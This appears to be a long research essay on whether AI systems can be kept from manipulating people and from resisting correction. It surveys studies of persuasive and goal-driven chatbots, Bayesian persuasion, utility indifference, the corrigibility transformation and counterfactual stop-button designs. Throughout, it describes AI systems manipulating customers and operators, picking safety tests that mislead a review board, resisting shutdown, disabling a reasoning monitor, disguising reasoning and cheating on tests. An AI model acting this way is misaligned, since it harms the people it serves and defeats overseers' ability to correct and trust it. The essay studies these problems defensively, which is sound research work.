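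People differ greatly in how far a conversation moves them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model that argued either for or against it. The researchers estimated how much a person's belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, would differ depending on which side the model argued. The gap was 17.5 points for the quarter of participants who were hardest to move and 39.1 points for the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while age and political identification made no reliable difference.

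Sorting people into fixed types wouldn't be enough either. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people's vulnerability varied with how a message used authority, urgency or social proof, even when the task stayed much the same. It concludes that vulnerability is not necessarily a lasting trait. An entry for "anxious operators" would then miss a calm operator whom the right wording makes anxious.

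Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, measured how current models adapt to what a customer reveals. They had fifteen models act as company chat assistants and, for each of up to 540 everyday decisions, recorded which of two options the model recommended without a company goal. They then wrote the other option into the hidden instructions as the company's goal. In one case, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight has to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

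Fourteen of the fifteen models pushed the company's option. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of its replies. To test whether the models targeted weakness, Jiang and colleagues compared each customer with a matched one who said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. Among the nine open-source models, the hidden goal increased the use of the customer's situation as leverage by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their matched controls, and by 6.7 points more for distressed customers than for theirs. But the models put less pressure on customers who said they didn't understand the subject than on those who said they did, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. Someone listing vulnerable groups in advance could easily have expected the models to put more pressure on both of these groups.

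Unlike the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained, these models got their goal from an instruction and didn't have to learn manipulation through feedback. Jiang and colleagues' attempt to detect the behaviour bears more directly on tailcalled's objection. They trained classifiers on labelled replies, and the best one identified with 79% accuracy, from a reply alone, whether a push exploited the customer's situation. General-purpose models acting as judges without such training averaged at most 62%. The trained classifiers could generalise beyond their examples, which a literal list can't do. They carried over fairly well to models they had never seen, but they did worse on vulnerabilities that were missing from their training data.

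### Influence by true statements

Arbital suggests letting the AI use only strategies from conservative categories that people have approved, rather than any strategy they haven't forbidden. Unforeseen tactics are then off limits by default. For communication, the obvious category to approve is true statements, and Nayebi's reward for truthfulness takes a similar approach. But true statements can still steer a decision, as a well-known example from economics shows.

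*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who must convict or acquit. She gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full result honestly. The judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation and why.

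His best design always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant. For an innocent one, it returns "innocent" with probability 4/7 and "guilty" with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the test returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. A judge who sees this result therefore knows that the chance of guilt is one half. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in a tie, and the prosecutor could break the tie by making the test slightly more accurate. She acquits the other 40 defendants, who are certainly innocent. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

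The table compares this with other investigations. The last column and the last row are worked out here from the same figures.

| Investigation | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | Verdicts that are just |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 70% |
| The prosecutor's best design | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 70% |
| One that always reveals the truth | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 100% |
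| One that always returns "guilty", before a judge who takes this as proof | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 30% |

With no report, the judge acquits everyone, so she is right about the 70 innocent defendants and wrong about the 30 guilty ones. With the prosecutor's reports, she convicts 60 people, of whom 30 are guilty and 30 are innocent. She is now right about all the guilty defendants and wrong about 30 innocent ones, so the reports add 60 convictions without changing her accuracy.

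The prosecutor gets this result even though the judge reasons correctly. Correct reasoning requires only that her belief after the report, averaged over the possible reports, equal her belief beforehand, and here it does, since 60% × 1/2 + 40% × 0 = 30%. The prosecutor gains because raising her belief to one half wins a conviction just as certainty would, while lowering it from 30% to zero loses him nothing, as she would have acquitted anyway. A stricter judge can limit his gain. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor's best design would get him 30/0.9, or about 33 convictions in 100.

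The prosecutor can fairly argue that this is not manipulation under the working definition, because the judge's verdict still depends on her own standard and on average she does no worse than if she had heard nothing. Under his design, however, she reaches 30 fewer just verdicts in every 100 than she would with the investigation that always reveals the truth. His defence also depends on her knowing how he chose the evidence. The judge in the last row doesn't know, and she does far worse than if she had heard nothing, although every report she receives accurately states what the investigation returned.

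An AI that selects its own safety tests would be in the prosecutor's position. Suppose a review board thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI is safe, and will leave it running only if that probability rises to at least 50%. The AI can propose a test that a safe AI always passes and an unsafe one passes three times in seven. The board then leaves it running 60% of the time, without anyone having told the board anything false.

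People rarely know how someone selected the facts they hear. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points when told to argue for it. In a separate experiment that also told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the rise was 4.55 points. Part of this drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model no longer argued for the theory and often gave facts that counted against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as before. The model didn't follow the rule perfectly, and an automated fact-checker still rated 5.9% of its claims as false, down from 22.8%. But the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims also raised belief, by about 5 points. Costello and colleagues think the model emphasised suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims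 side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. The truthfulness rule therefore removed a good part of the influence, more than the ban on lying did in the invented example, but a measurable effect remained.

AI systems can be influenced in the same way. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged truthful social media posts to suggest unsupported rumours. Twelve of the fourteen models they tested accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time.

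A stricter rule might also require the AI to mention every relevant fact. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave models six true facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and compared a neutral summary with one written for an institution that wanted a particular outcome. Across 160 scenarios and 12 versions of current models, the institution's goal hardly changed which facts the models included, but they tended to put the favourable facts earlier and describe the evidence more favourably, such as calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". A model can therefore satisfy a rule about truth and completeness while still favouring one side, though the study didn't measure how the summaries affected readers' decisions. A rule about fair order and emphasis would need to specify which facts count in favour of an option. As Giannouris and colleagues note, the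 same fact can favour an option for one person and count against it for another, so whoever wrote the rule would first have to know what each listener was trying to achieve.

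## Rewarding correction, or making the AI indifferent to it

Rules about truth, completeness and emphasis restrict how an AI may influence people, but the AI still gains when they decide in its favour. Soares and colleagues objected to this kind of restraint. They thought it a mistake to build a system that searches for ways round a penalty for deception, even if it never finds one. They wanted to remove the motive instead. If an AI gains nothing from what people decide, it has no reason to manipulate them, and its developers may never need to define manipulation.

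A developer could try to keep an AI from resisting correction by rewarding it for accepting correction, or by adjusting its rewards so that correction makes no difference to it.

### Paying for correction

In *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) studied rewarding correction in an environment with three states, A, B and C, which he later reused to introduce his measure. If the agent disables correction with its first move, it can then go to any state. Otherwise, the human corrects it and it ends in A. The agent has ten steps, and its reward depends only on where it is at the end. Turner calls the agent strictly corrigible if disabling correction is never among its best first moves, and weakly corrigible if some other first move is at least as good as disabling correction.

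If the reward can depend on whether the human corrected the agent, there are four possible endings: A after correction, and A, B or C after the agent disables correction. The agent strictly prefers correction only if the corrected A has a higher reward than each of the other three. Turner takes any four rewards, assigns them to the endings in every possible order, and finds that this happens in at most a quarter of the orders.

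If the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent was corrected, only three endings can differ in reward. When those three rewards are unequal, A has the largest in a third of the possible arrangements. Correction is then tied for best, because the agent could also disable it and walk to A unaided. With n states instead of three, the fractions become 1/(n + 1) and 1/n, so in an environment with 99 states about one arrangement in a hundred favours correction. These are fractions of the possible reward functions, not the probability that a developer would choose a bad one.

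The favourable cases are of limited use. When the reward ignores correction, the agent is willing to be sent to A only if no other state gives it more reward, so it already had no reason to go elsewhere. People want corrigibility so that they can change their minds, which requires an agent that would accept being sent to A, B or C.

Turner proves that no reward function that ignores correction can make the agent strictly prefer being corrected. Suppose the human wants to send the agent to C. For the agent to strictly prefer this correction, reaching C through correction must give more reward than any state it could reach by disabling correction, including C. But C gives the same reward either way. The agent can be weakly corrigible to all three corrections only if A, B and C all give the same reward, and then it has no reason to choose one action over another.

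Rewarding the agent for being corrected makes it accept correction, but can also make it manipulate the human into correcting it. Suppose A, B and C give rewards of 1, 3 and 2, and the agent gets an extra 10 if the human has corrected it. Disabling correction now earns at most 3 and accepting it earns at least 11, so the agent strictly prefers every correction. Now suppose the human is satisfied and would correct the agent only if manipulated into doing so. The agent can earn 3 without manipulation and at least 11 with it, so it manipulates the human.

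The title of Turner's post refers to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, in which an agent with consistent preferences has a fixed ranking of uncertain outcomes. Here, the ranking stays the same when the environment changes, so an agent that ranks corrected endings above uncorrected ones seeks correction whether or not anyone wants to correct it.

Soares and colleagues found the same difficulty with a shutdown button. If the reward for shutdown is too low, the AI will sacrifice some progress on its ordinary goal to keep the button from being pressed. If the reward is too high, it will sacrifice some progress to get the button pressed, and an AI that can't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it.

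*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) nevertheless defends giving an AI the goal of being shut down. An AI with access to its own off-button would press it, and one that had worked out how to escape human control would shut down instead of harming people. Goldstein doesn't consider the objection about manipulation very serious. An AI that can press its own off-button doesn't need to manipulate anyone into pressing it, but this answer doesn't extend to other corrections, where people have to decide what the AI should do next.

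Koen Holtman, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that Turner's proof covers only rewards that depend on the final state. A reward that scores the whole course of events can penalize disabling correction. Turner had considered this and called it "a hacky prohibition". Holtman replied that the proof suggests corrigibility may need such prohibitions, because corrigibility concerns the methods an agent uses rather than the final state it reaches.

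Holtman is right about the scope of the proof, and his remedy works in this environment because disabling correction is a single, labelled action. Manipulation has no such label, so a prohibition on it would have the same problem as a list of prohibited actions, which an AI can get around by substituting actions that aren't on the list. Turner saw more promise in rewards that depend on the environment's rules, such as attainable utility preservation, though he didn't think they solved the problem.

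In 2023 Turner added a note that the post was correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that using rewards to adjust a network doesn't make the reward the network's goal or its behaviour optimal. His fractions therefore can't predict how often real models will resist correction. The problem with the bonus depends less on perfect optimisation, because training that rewards an AI for being corrected can also reinforce whatever it did to cause the correction.

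### Compensating the AI exactly

A fixed reward is too low or too high in most situations, so Stuart Armstrong proposed one that adjusts itself. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as combining two goals with a switch between them. The AI should want to keep the switch working, but it should not want to cause or prevent a press.

Soares and colleagues write U_N for the AI's payoff from normal operation, U_S for its payoff from shutting down properly, and a₁ for its first action. The combined payoff is

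U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where the compensating term is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

E stands for expected value. The term adds the value the AI would have expected from carrying on and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. Suppose carrying on is worth 100 and shutting down 20, so the compensation is 80. The AI can talk honestly to its programmers, or use 1 point of effort to dissuade them from pressing the button.

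| First action | Chance of a press | Expected payoff without compensation | Expected payoff with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk honestly | 50% | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 | 100 |
| Dissuade the programmers | 10% | 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 20 = 91.1 | 99 |

Dissuading the programmers gains the AI 31.1 points without compensation, but with compensation the AI only loses the one point that the effort takes. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the AI will not give up any amount of U_N just to change the probability that somebody presses the button. If somebody does press it, the AI then pursues U_S.

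An AI has an incentive to control an instruction if it can raise its payoff by changing that instruction. The compensation removes this incentive because the instruction no longer affects the payoff. The AI can still influence the instruction, and may change it as a side effect of actions it takes for other reasons.

Suppose Carey and Everitt's chatbot earns 1 point for every conversation that continues, and its developers add a compensating point whenever a user asks to stop. The chatbot now earns 1 point whether it talks plainly or uses the hook, the manipulative reply that makes everyone stay, so it has no reason to use the hook or to avoid it. If emotional replies also earn it 0.1 points in higher ratings, it will use them to get those ratings and, as a side effect, manipulate users who wanted to leave into staying.

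A commenter on Turner's post suggested using indifference in the three-state environment, and Turner objected that manipulation would still be tied for best. The commenter also gave a starker example, in which a human is about to correct the AI anyway. The AI could manipulate the human into doing so one step earlier and then erase their memory of it, leaving everything exactly as it would have been. An AI that cares only about results would have no reason to prefer honesty.

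### What an indifferent AI neglects

Indifference also removes motives that people would like the AI to have. The AI gains nothing by repairing the button if it breaks, or by telling the programmers about a fault they haven't noticed that would make them press it. It has no motive to hide the fault either, but a corrigible AI should report it.

The same goes for new machines. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt when somebody presses the AI's shutdown button, but this takes a little extra work. Suppose careful software gives U_N = 100 and U_S = 20, while careless software gives U_N = 101 and U_S = −1,000, because the machines would keep running after a shutdown. The compensation is 80 for the careful version and 1,101 for the careless one, so the AI expects 100 from the careful version and 101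 from the careless one, whether or not anyone presses the button. It chooses the careless version because the compensation cancels the loss from a shutdown, however large that loss is.

Indifference can even create new reasons to control the button. In another of their examples, the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points, but it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the AI would expect 10 points without a press, and the compensation would raise its score after a press to 10 as well. The AI therefore builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

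If people take the place of the arm, the AI has a reason to manipulate them. An AI that can't reach the button could commit itself to doing damage whenever it gets bad news, so that somebody shuts it down. If its programmers tend to shut it down after events it counts as very good news, it has a reason to change that tendency. These incentives arise because the compensation is calculated only from the cases in which nobody presses the button, and the AI can influence which cases those are. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but they thought the neglect of subsystems would be harder to fix. Later work developed the counterfactual approach as causal indifference.

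### Indifference and sensible bets

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* argues that some odd behaviour is unavoidable. The proof concerns an AI that pursues some payoff and is supposed to be indifferent to an event, such as its own shutdown. It considers two conditions:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the AI prefers the one with the higher expected payoff.
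- **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected payoff than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the AI prefers that action, even if the other makes a better-paid result more likely.

In the example, Northland and Southland are at war, and an agent wants to profit from betting on the winner but should be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is such a persuasive peacemaker that the country he visits will probably surrender and has only a 10% chance of winning. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

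| Courier's destination and bet | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| To Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| To Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| To Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane betting requires a bet on Southland, which has an expected payoff of 0.8 instead of 0.1. But sending him to Southland with the same bet pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer that. Once the courier is going to Southland, sane betting requires a bet on Northland. Sending him to Northland with that bet again pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so the agent must prefer that too. The courier is then going to Northland again, so the agent's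 preferences are circular. A similar example exists for any payoff that gives at least two outcomes different values.

Armstrong's compensation satisfies weak indifference, so it has to break the other condition. Suppose an AI that values paperclips can bet on whether it will be shut down. It gains one paperclip if nobody presses the shutdown button and loses a million if somebody does. The bet doesn't affect whether anyone presses the button. The compensated AI accepts the bet however likely shutdown is, because it chooses as though nobody will press the button.

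The proof shows that a designer has to give up at least one of the conditions, not that safe shutdown is impossible, and the post recommends doing so in clear, limited ways. A commenter questioned whether sane betting is desirable. For example, an AI that wants to raise human intelligence could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and also makes everyone love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance that someone presses the shutdown button is close to zero in both cases, so sane betting favours the virus. The condition compares how likely a press is but doesn't account for why people don't press the button, and that reason is what separates persuasion by good work from manipulation.

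Another commenter thought indifference was the wrong aim, since a corrigible AI should want to shut down when its users want it to. The reply was that if an AI wants this and also wants to keep running, it has a reason to influence what its users want.

### Choosing as if the AI could refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), accepted for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, presents a different method, which turns almost any goal into one that leads an AI to accept updates, including shutdown. The method has three steps.

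1. Developers give the AI a free way to refuse any update that people send through designated channels. Every action now has two parts: what the AI does, and whether it accepts or refuses updates while doing it.
2. For each thing it could do, the AI predicts how well its original goal would fare if it did that and refused updates.
3. The AI receives this prediction as its reward, even if it actually accepts updates, and a small bonus if it does accept them. It considers only the reward for its current choice, and that reward arrives before the action takes effect.

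The reward is R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ × i, where i is 1 if the AI accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them. Q(s, a₀) is the predicted total payoff, under the original goal, of taking the same action but refusing updates, and δ is the bonus for accepting them.

In Hudson's example, an AI has to reach a target. The direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the route disables the tile. The following numbers are invented. The target is worth 10 by the direct route and 9 after a detour to the button, the tile triggers a shutdown request half the time, and the bonus is 2.

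| Plan | Payoff under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 12 |
| Disable the tile first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the tile first, accept shutdown | 9 | 11 |

Under the original goal, the AI goes directly and refuses to shut down. If its developers forbid refusals, it disables the tile first, which is the nearest unblocked strategy. After the transformation, it goes directly and accepts shutdown. Because it could refuse without penalty, it has no reason to take the detour, and the bonus makes accepting better than refusing.

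The bonus also avoids the fault in Turner's example. The AI earns it for being willing to accept an update, whether or not anyone sends one, so it gains nothing by getting people to correct it. The AI wouldn't build the arm in the coin example either. The prediction assumes that the AI refuses the arm's shutdown request, so the arm can't hide the bad result.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that blocking updates would never change which actions are best. Until someone requests an update, the AI performs as well on the original goal as it did before the transformation, and no other corrigible goal does better. The AI will also allow people to interrupt an action partway through, and has no incentive to tamper with its own goal. These results require that the original goal place no intrinsic value on its own survival. The performance guarantee also requires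 that the AI's goal affect the world only through the AI's actions.

To make the AI build only corrigible successors, Hudson adds a penalty for actions that create incorrigible ones. The proof assumes that the set of these actions is known. For the near future, Hudson suggests approximating this set by actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This again relies on a list of actions, with the weaknesses of any such list.

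### How the transformation performed

Hudson first tested the method on small neural networks in a grid. Each agent had to reach a goal past two tiles that each sent a shutdown 90% of the time. Only one tile was a designated shutdown channel, and each had its own button that disabled it. With the designated tile active, the transformed agents accepted a shutdown from it in 89% to 92% of 64 training runs, about as often as it sent one. Agents with ordinary training, or with an extra reward for accepting shutdown, did so in less than 10% of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse shutdown mostly disabled the designated tile, in 63% of runs when both tiles were active and 80% when it was the only active one.

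In the second test, agents collected fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made them avoid unripe fruit. Ordinary agents refused the update about 95% of the time. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. In the environment with the most fruit, they picked 0.33 supervised fruit per episode, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents. The transformed agents accepted the update 95% to 98% of the time. A large reward for updates worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce.

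The third test used the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. They had to pass programming tests that were impossible without cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning and would stop them if it detected an intention to cheat. When Hudson told them they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. With the transformed goal in the prompt, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They cheated on about nine in ten problems with or without the transformed goal.

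The grid results are good evidence that the mechanism works when the ways of avoiding correction are few and carry a penalty. The language-model result is weaker evidence, because the drop may show little more than that the models followed an instruction. The ordinary prompt told them to pass without the monitor catching them, while the transformed one told them to act as though they would disable it, "but without actually disabling the monitor". Hudson didn't compare the transformed prompt with a plain request to leave the monitor on. None of the three tests let an AI influence a person who was deciding whether to correct it.

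### Free manipulation and useful manipulation

The transformation isn't defined in terms of manipulation, but the argument for it covers some manipulation. An AI that is no worse off for refusing updates has no reason to spend effort persuading people not to send them. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that this doesn't discourage ways of preventing updates that also leave the AI no worse off, and recommends setting up the update channels so that disrupting them always leaves it at least slightly worse off.

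That is feasible for a cable or a button, but much harder for a conversation. For example, an assistant that reports to its operator every morning can begin with its successes or its failures. Both reports take the same time to write and earn the same reward under the transformed goal, but beginning with the successes may make the operator less likely to send an update.

If the manipulation also serves the original goal in some other way, there is no tie, and the AI prefers to manipulate. Suppose the assistant's goal includes the operator's satisfaction, and a cheerful report makes the operator happier. The transformation preserves the original ranking of everything the AI could do apart from refusing updates, so the cheerful report still ranks highest. Hudson recognises that an AI can prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and suggests separate work on making AI systems act conservatively.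 The transformation also relies on the original goal to keep people informed enough to know when to request a shutdown.

### Whether non-manipulation can be an ordinary goal

Hudson had already defended this division of labour in an essay, *Simplifying Corrigibility*, which proposes reducing corrigibility to a single property, that the AI doesn't resist changes to its goal. Hudson considers this the only part that is "anti-natural", meaning that a ranking of final outcomes can't easily express it. Developers can write everything else they want into the goal. For example, it would be disastrous for a corrigible AI to build an incorrigible one, but so would steering an asteroid into the Earth, and people don't usually call that a failure of corrigibility. Hudson would prevent both by making the AI favour low-impact outcomes that people can reverse.

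Max Harms, who posts as Raelifin and has argued that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, pointed out that the essay's list of requirements left out the 2015 condition on manipulation. He asked whether it belonged to corrigibility, safe exploration or neither. Hudson assigned it to safe exploration, arguing that manipulating the programmers would have drastic and permanent effects. An AI indifferent to changes in its goal could then have a preference against manipulating people.

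The follow-up question in the discussion of *Simplifying Corrigibility* was how anyone could tell, from the physical state of the universe in 100 years, whether the AI had manipulated somebody in 2032. Harms had also described an AI that moves around a grid and should eat apples but, more importantly, never walk within five squares of a flag. The final board shows which apples are gone but not where the AI walked. Hudson replied that the tools for making an AI's actions low-impact and reversible don't exist yet, but that if researchers developed them, the AI would avoid manipulation for a time, and people could use that time to align it fully.

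Another commenter thought developers could instruct an AI not to manipulate them and agree with it on a definition, since language models already understand the word "manipulation" well enough. Hudson doubted that models understand it that well. An AI whose goal is slightly wrong might also weigh the instruction against everything else it values and decide that some manipulation is worth it.

Hudson's division lets developers start with a rough preference against manipulation and improve it when they find mistakes, if the AI really doesn't resist updates. But manipulation seems to be anti-natural in Hudson's own sense, because two histories can end in the same state even though only one of them involved manipulation, as in the example of the erased memory. A preference for low impact would more easily catch the drastic, permanent cases that Hudson has in mind than a few well-chosen words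 before a decision. People must also notice that a preference against manipulation is faulty before they can improve it, which is harder if the AI has been influencing what they notice.

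## Scoring the AI as if it could not affect the human's decision

A developer can reward an AI for how well it would do if nothing it did could affect the human's decision. Manipulating the human then does not increase the AI's reward, whatever form the manipulation takes. The forum user tailcalled, who objected to Turner's way of writing manipulation into a game's rules, proposed a design of this kind in *Stop button* (2021). Giving the AI a preference against manipulation instead would require the developer to describe manipulation, and compensating it for shutdown can give it new reasons to control the button.

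### Two imagined worlds

The AI earns a payoff B if its stop button goes down and it then shuts down, say within a minute. V is the payoff for its ordinary task, and can be anything the developers originally had in mind, even something unsafe. The developers then imagine two worlds. In world s a human tries to press the button, and in world f nobody ever tries. The AI's score is

U = B_s + V_f

so it should stop in the first world and get on with its task in the second.

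In both worlds, the developers set by intervention whether the human wants to press the button. The human tries to press it in world s, even if the AI has argued against it, and does not try in world f, even if the AI is doing obvious harm.

Suppose, for example, that B is worth 1, V is worth 10, and the AI loses 0.1 of V if it destroys the button or argues with the human. The last column gives the payoff of an ordinary AI that cares only about V, when a human is about to press the button.

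| The AI's act | B_s | V_f | Score | V alone, with a human about to press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Destroy the button | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Press the button itself | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Talk the human out of pressing | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 9.9 |

The ordinary AI gains 9.9 points by talking the human out of pressing. Under tailcalled's score, the same conversation loses it 0.1 points, because the effort is wasted in both worlds. In world s the human tries to press anyway, and in world f there is nobody to dissuade. The calculation does not describe the method of persuasion, so the result is the same for lies, threats and guilt.

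An AI that gives up 0.1 to tell the human honestly about a fault that ought to make them press the button also scores 10.9. The design doesn't need a line between manipulation and legitimate influence because it rewards neither. Carey and Everitt criticise a close relative of the design for giving the AI no incentive to inform the human properly. If the conversation doesn't lower the AI's score, manipulation and silence both score 11.

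tailcalled suggested producing such an AI by training it in simulations. Some runs take place in world s, where the AI earns B, and others in world f, where it earns V. The AI can find out which world it is in only by watching whether people try to stop it, so it learns to treat their behaviour as information about what it should do. tailcalled compared this to an AI that starts 50% sure it should stop and assumes it cannot influence the answer.

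The relative sizes of B and V matter more than they appear to in the table. In world f, nobody presses the button on purpose, but a falling box might hit it. If the chance of such an accident is p, the AI loses an expected 10p by leaving the button alone and 1 by destroying it. If we ignore the effort of destroying the button, the AI does so once p exceeds 10%. If V were 10,000, it would do so at any chance above one in 10,000. The AI would do even better by shielding the button from boxes while still letting people press it, if it could tell the two apart.

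### Which link each method cuts

Jessica Taylor had earlier used the same device on a different variable. In *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, she imagines a hidden mechanism inside the button. With a tiny probability ε the mechanism holds the button up, however hard anyone pushes. With the same probability it pulls the button down by itself, and otherwise the button works normally. The AI's payoff depends only on the two rare cases, and is roughly

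U = ε × (q × E[Uₐ | do(not pressed)] + (1 − q) × E[U_b | do(pressed)])

where Uₐ is the payoff for the task, U_b is the payoff for shutting down, and q is a weight between 0 and 1. Carey and Everitt call this approach causal indifference. Unlike under Armstrong's compensation, the AI can't influence which cases count towards its payoff, because the developers set the button by hand.

Taylor's payoff treats whether the button goes down as independent of whether the person pushes it, but the AI can still influence whether the person wants to push it. She credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with noticing that if people push the button and it doesn't go down, they may try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. Suppose half of the operators would want to push the button and, on finding it stuck, would attack the AI, reducing its payoff from 10 to 5. The AI then expects 7.5 in the case where the button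 stays up. If it instead gives up 0.1 to manipulate everyone beforehand so that they are content, it expects 9.9.

tailcalled's intervention comes one step earlier, at the wish to press. If nobody in world f wants to stop the AI, nobody fetches a bomb, and the AI gains nothing by making people content.

In another post, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor formalised an idea of Chris Olah's. The AI picks whatever does best while it treats a chosen variable, such as the button, as independent of its action. But the probabilities it uses for that variable must match what its own plan would bring about. In her example, the AI has four options:

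- shut down at once, worth 10 if somebody presses the button and 0 if not;
- press the button and then shut down, worth 5 if pressed and 0 if not;
- make 10 paperclips, which leads people to press the button, worth 0 if pressed and 10 if not;
- destroy the button and make 9 paperclips, worth 0 if pressed and 9 if not.

No single option is stable. If the AI plans to make 10 paperclips, it expects the button to be pressed, in which case shutting down would be better. If it plans to shut down, it expects no press, and making paperclips would be better. The only stable plan is to choose each of these options with 50% probability, which makes a press 50% likely and each option worth 5. Destroying the button is worth only 4.5, so the AI leaves it alone. But half the time it shuts down although nobody presses the button, and half the time it makes paperclips, which leads to the button being pressed.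 Evidently, removing the AI's motive to control the button does not ensure that it responds to the button sensibly.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise Taylor's idea to longer sequences of decisions. They divide the state of the world into a robust part, which developers can safely reward the AI for changing, and a delicate part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs, for example, are delicate.

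The method represents causes in the model as arrows and deletes every arrow that runs from the AI's actions, or from the robust part of the world, into the later delicate part. This removes both the AI's direct influence on the delicate part and its indirect influence through the robust part. The delicate variables then take the values they would have had if the AI had taken some default action, and the AI's score is its payoff in this altered model.

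In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, a developer could treat the user's request as delicate and plain talk as the default. The chatbot's score would then depend on what the user would have asked for after plain talk, so the chatbot would gain nothing by using the hook that makes everybody stay. But this removes only the motive to influence the request. A chatbot that earns points for continued conversations would still gain by ignoring requests to stop, a problem that tailcalled's B_s deals with separately.

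| Method | What the developer sets by hand | Link that this cuts | Values used in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal indifference | Whether the button goes down | From the person's hand to the button | Pressed and not pressed |
| *Stop button* | Whether a human wants to press | From everything the AI does to the human's wish | Wants to and doesn't |
| Path-specific objectives | Any variable the developer calls delicate | From the AI's actions to that variable, directly or through the rest of the world | Whatever would have followed a default action |

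### Influence without a motive

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. An agent scored as if the person stays on the path takes the long way round. When the researchers made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the now-clear short path.

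Farquhar and colleagues often want this flexibility because it lets the agent adapt to changes it didn't seek. It is less attractive for human decisions, because an AI of this kind would have no motive to deceive its operator but could take full advantage if somebody else had already done so. Similarly, in one of tailcalled's test cases, hostile aliens alter people's brains to make them want to press the stop button, and the AI presses it for them and keeps a high score.

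The second experiment used a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users clicked on articles they liked and became more interested in whatever the service showed them. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, and selected recommendation programs by how well they would have done if they hadn't shaped those preferences. Preferences drifted more slowly than with ordinary selection, and accuracy was only slightly lower. Preferences still drifted because accurate recommendations keep showing people the same topics. Random recommendations also caused some drift.

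The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences might be stable, since these already withstand pressure from many sides, but note that this could fail if, for example, the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them. They know of no general way to prove stability.

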